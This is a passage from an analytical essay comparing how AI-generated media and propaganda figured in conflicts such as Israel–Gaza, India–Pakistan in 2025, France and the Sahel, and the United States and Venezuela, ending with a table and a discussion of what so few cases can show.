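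The Palestinian side's online advantage is also older than generative media. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (Zafeiropoulos, Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) cites a study of about three million tweets from the 2014 Gaza war, in which activist and witness accounts dominated and pro-Palestinian posts were much more numerous. The paper's own analysis covers 87,617 messages from 16 Telegram channels. Pro-Israel channels mostly wrote about deaths in a neutral, report-like style, while pro-Palestinian channels were much more negative. Zafeiropoulos and colleagues attribute the difference to one side acting and the other suffering the effects, and a state can't easily buy the position of the side that suffers.

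By spring 2026, a median of 67 percent of people in 36 countries viewed Israel unfavourably and 25 percent favourably (Silver and Clancy 2026, for Pew). Pew's *Negative views of Israel have become more common in some countries* records a rise in unfavourable views since 2025 of ten points in South Korea and nine in Italy, Germany and Argentina. Most of the 2026 interviews took place after the attack on Iran, so the rise does not reflect Gaza alone. The polling also does not separate the effect of propaganda from that of events, and tens of thousands of deaths would have harmed Israel's reputation without any campaign.

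The political results were limited. Britain, Canada, Australia and France recognized a Palestinian state in September 2025, but Israel kept fighting until a ceasefire the next month.

### India and Pakistan

India has an economy about ten times the size of Pakistan's, and in 2024 it spent $86.1 billion on its armed forces to Pakistan's $10.2 billion. The two countries fought for four days in May 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir.

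Supporters of both sides circulated fabrications. The most successful one, which favoured India, was footage of an old press conference altered so that Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to admit the loss of two jets. It drew hundreds of thousands of views on X, and several Indian news outlets ran the story. Indian television channels also falsely reported, without using AI, that India's navy had attacked Karachi and that Pakistan's capital was falling.

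On the other side, the Pakistani government posted a clip from the video game Arma 3 on X as if it showed real combat. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called his air force the undisputed king of the skies. He was quoting a fake front page, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn exposed partly by pointing out the page's spelling mistakes.

India also had more control over online platforms. On 8 May, X said the Indian government had ordered it to block access in India to more than 8,000 accounts, including those of international news organizations. X objected but complied. Few governments govern a market so large that platforms hesitate to refuse their orders.

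Pakistan nevertheless did better with foreign audiences on the question that interested them most, whether it had shot down a Rafale, the French fighter India had recently bought. Pakistan claimed five Indian aircraft, including three Rafales. Reuters reported on 8 May that two American officials had high confidence that Pakistan had used a Chinese-made J-10 to shoot down at least two Indian jets, and one of them said that at least one was a Rafale. France's air force chief later said he had seen evidence of three losses, one of them a Rafale. India did not admit until the end of May that it had lost aircraft, and it would not say how many, so for weeks others shaped the account. Pakistan's claim was exaggerated but partly true, and foreign officials with no reason to favor Pakistan supported the true part.

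China, which is far richer than either country, may have made the most skilful use of generative media in this conflict. In July 2025 the Associated Press reported that, according to French intelligence, Chinese defence attachés had lobbied other governments against buying the Rafale. At the same time, more than 1,000 newly created accounts praised Chinese weapons, and online posts carried AI-generated content and doctored pictures of supposed Rafale wreckage. French officials could not tie the online campaign directly to the Chinese government, which denied the accusation. In November 2025 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, did attribute the online campaign to China.

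If the accusation is right, the AI images accompanied a real event that would have interested air forces anyway. Their effect on sales is hard to see. Ukraine signed a letter of intent for up to 100 Rafales that November.

### The Sahel's military governments and France

Military officers took power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023 and expelled the French forces that had been fighting jihadist groups in the region. France's economy is more than a hundred times the size of Burkina Faso's.

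In January 2023, AI-generated videos circulated in which smartly dressed "pan-Africanists" with American accents urged people to support Burkina Faso's military government. The speakers were avatars from Synthesia, a London company that sells synthetic presenters. The company banned the customer, and The Guardian later interviewed people who had not known their faces were appearing in political propaganda.

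By 2025 there were many more videos, centred on Burkina Faso's young leader, Captain Ibrahim Traoré. Cloned voices of Beyoncé, R. Kelly and Justin Bieber praised him in songs, some of which drew large audiences in other African countries and among Africans abroad. Many of the videos seem to come from channels outside the country that can earn advertising money. The government benefited from videos it may not have ordered, as also happened in the Iran war.

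The videos cannot explain why France lost its influence, because that had already happened. French troops left Mali in August 2022, Burkina Faso in February 2023 and Niger in December 2023, and the best-known Traoré videos came at least a year later. France had a colonial past and had run military operations for a decade while the violence spread. The new governments also suspended Radio France Internationale and the television channel France 24, both funded by the French state, in Mali in 2022, in Burkina Faso in stages from December 2022 and in Niger in 2023.

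France won one dispute through its superior equipment. In April 2022, after France handed over a base at Gossi in Mali, a social media account accused French soldiers of leaving a mass grave behind. The French army published drone footage that it said showed Russian mercenaries burying the bodies. Many foreign news organizations accepted the evidence, but it did not save France's position in the region. A government can convince people who weigh evidence of a particular fact and still lose the support of a public that is angry about something else.

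A fake from the Sahel also embarrassed France at home. In December 2025, an AI video of a television journalist announcing a coup in Paris drew more than ten million views on Facebook. President Macron said a worried African head of state had contacted him about it, and complained that Meta had refused a request to remove it. AFP traced the video to a teenager in Burkina Faso who made such clips to earn money. One person with a cheap tool could thus reach more people than many broadcasts do, and even the French president could not get the video removed immediately. Yet nothing suggests that it changed French politics.

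### Venezuela

Venezuela is the clearest example here of a weaker side that gained little. From 2021, its state television aired a mocking cartoon, *Súper Bigote*, in which a superhero based on President Nicolás Maduro fought a villain in the White House. In early 2023, it showed reports from an invented English-language outlet, House of News, whose presenters were AI avatars made with Synthesia. Neither was as popular internationally as the Lego-style videos.

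In September 2025, Trump posted footage of an American strike on a boat that he said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, said the video appeared to be AI-generated and cited Google's chatbot Gemini as evidence. Reuters' initial checks found no sign of manipulation. The attempt to use the liar's dividend failed, partly because the American government boasted about the strike. On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and seized Maduro.

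American opinion on Venezuela is a useful comparison for the Iran war. In a CBS News/YouGov poll of November 2025, 70 percent of Americans opposed military action in Venezuela, though few of them are likely to have seen much Venezuelan propaganda. An unpopular president and unclear war aims can apparently produce majority opposition without a viral campaign from the other side.

### How much the comparison can bear

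The table includes Iran for comparison. The last two columns are judgments, and another reader could fairly dispute some of them.

| Conflict | Richer side | Main uses of generative media | Whose account convinced more outsiders | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | Russia | Mostly Russian: fake surrenders and fake captures | Ukraine, most strongly in 2022 | Credibility, with help from allies |
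| Israel and Gaza | Israel | Symbolic images on both sides; paid Israeli campaigns | Palestinians | Real footage and existing sympathy |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | India | Fakes on both sides; reported Chinese campaign | Pakistan, on the Rafale | A partly true claim with foreign confirmation |
| France and the Sahel | France | Videos and songs praising Traoré | The military governments, among many Africans | France's record and closed channels |
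| United States and Venezuela | United States | Synthetic presenters; a real video called fake | Neither | Little credibility on either side |
| United States, Israel and Iran | United States and Israel | Lego-style videos, memes and fake strikes | Neither clearly; Iran won attention | Story and humour; an unpopular war |

Iran looks typical in winning sympathy or attention abroad, as weaker sides often do. Ukrainians and Palestinians did so on a larger scale, but mainly with real footage and confirmation from others. Iran is unusual because its most successful material was openly artificial and funny. Burkina Faso's videos are the closest parallel, but they celebrate a leader more than they mock an opponent.

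The conflicts allow a rough test of two explanations of Iran's success. If Salami is right that cheap clips explain it, Venezuela should have done better, though its clips may simply have been bad. Brandt's explanation, that Iran benefited from its opponent's poor reputation, also fits the other cases better. Russia had money and good tools, but most Americans and Europeans preferred its opponent, and its videos had little effect that polls can detect. The reputations of France and Israel were already falling.

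However, these conflicts are a poor sample. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since 1946. The table includes the ones it does because journalists and fact-checkers covered them, and they cover a war more often when it interests English-speaking audiences or produces a striking clip. Hardly anyone has measured the effect of AI videos in Sudan or Myanmar.

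The bias runs in both directions. Attention to successes makes cheap tools look more powerful than they are, but reporters also enjoy covering ridiculous failures such as the Zelensky deepfake, and a fake that fooled everyone would not appear in the table.

Even if the five conflicts other than Iran had been drawn at random, and generative media had narrowed the gap in none of them, it could still narrow the gap in as many as 45 percent of conflicts. At that rate, a random sample of five would include no such case about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The real uncertainty is greater because the cases are not independent. They share the same few platforms, and the same American president was in office for much of the period.

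Five or six cases can disprove the claim that cheap tools always help the weaker side and can reveal causes that a study of Iran alone would miss, but they can't show how often the tools narrow the gap. To find that out, researchers would have to list the conflicts before knowing which side had gone viral, then measure both sides' audiences and reputations in each, including wars in which neither side posted anything memorable.
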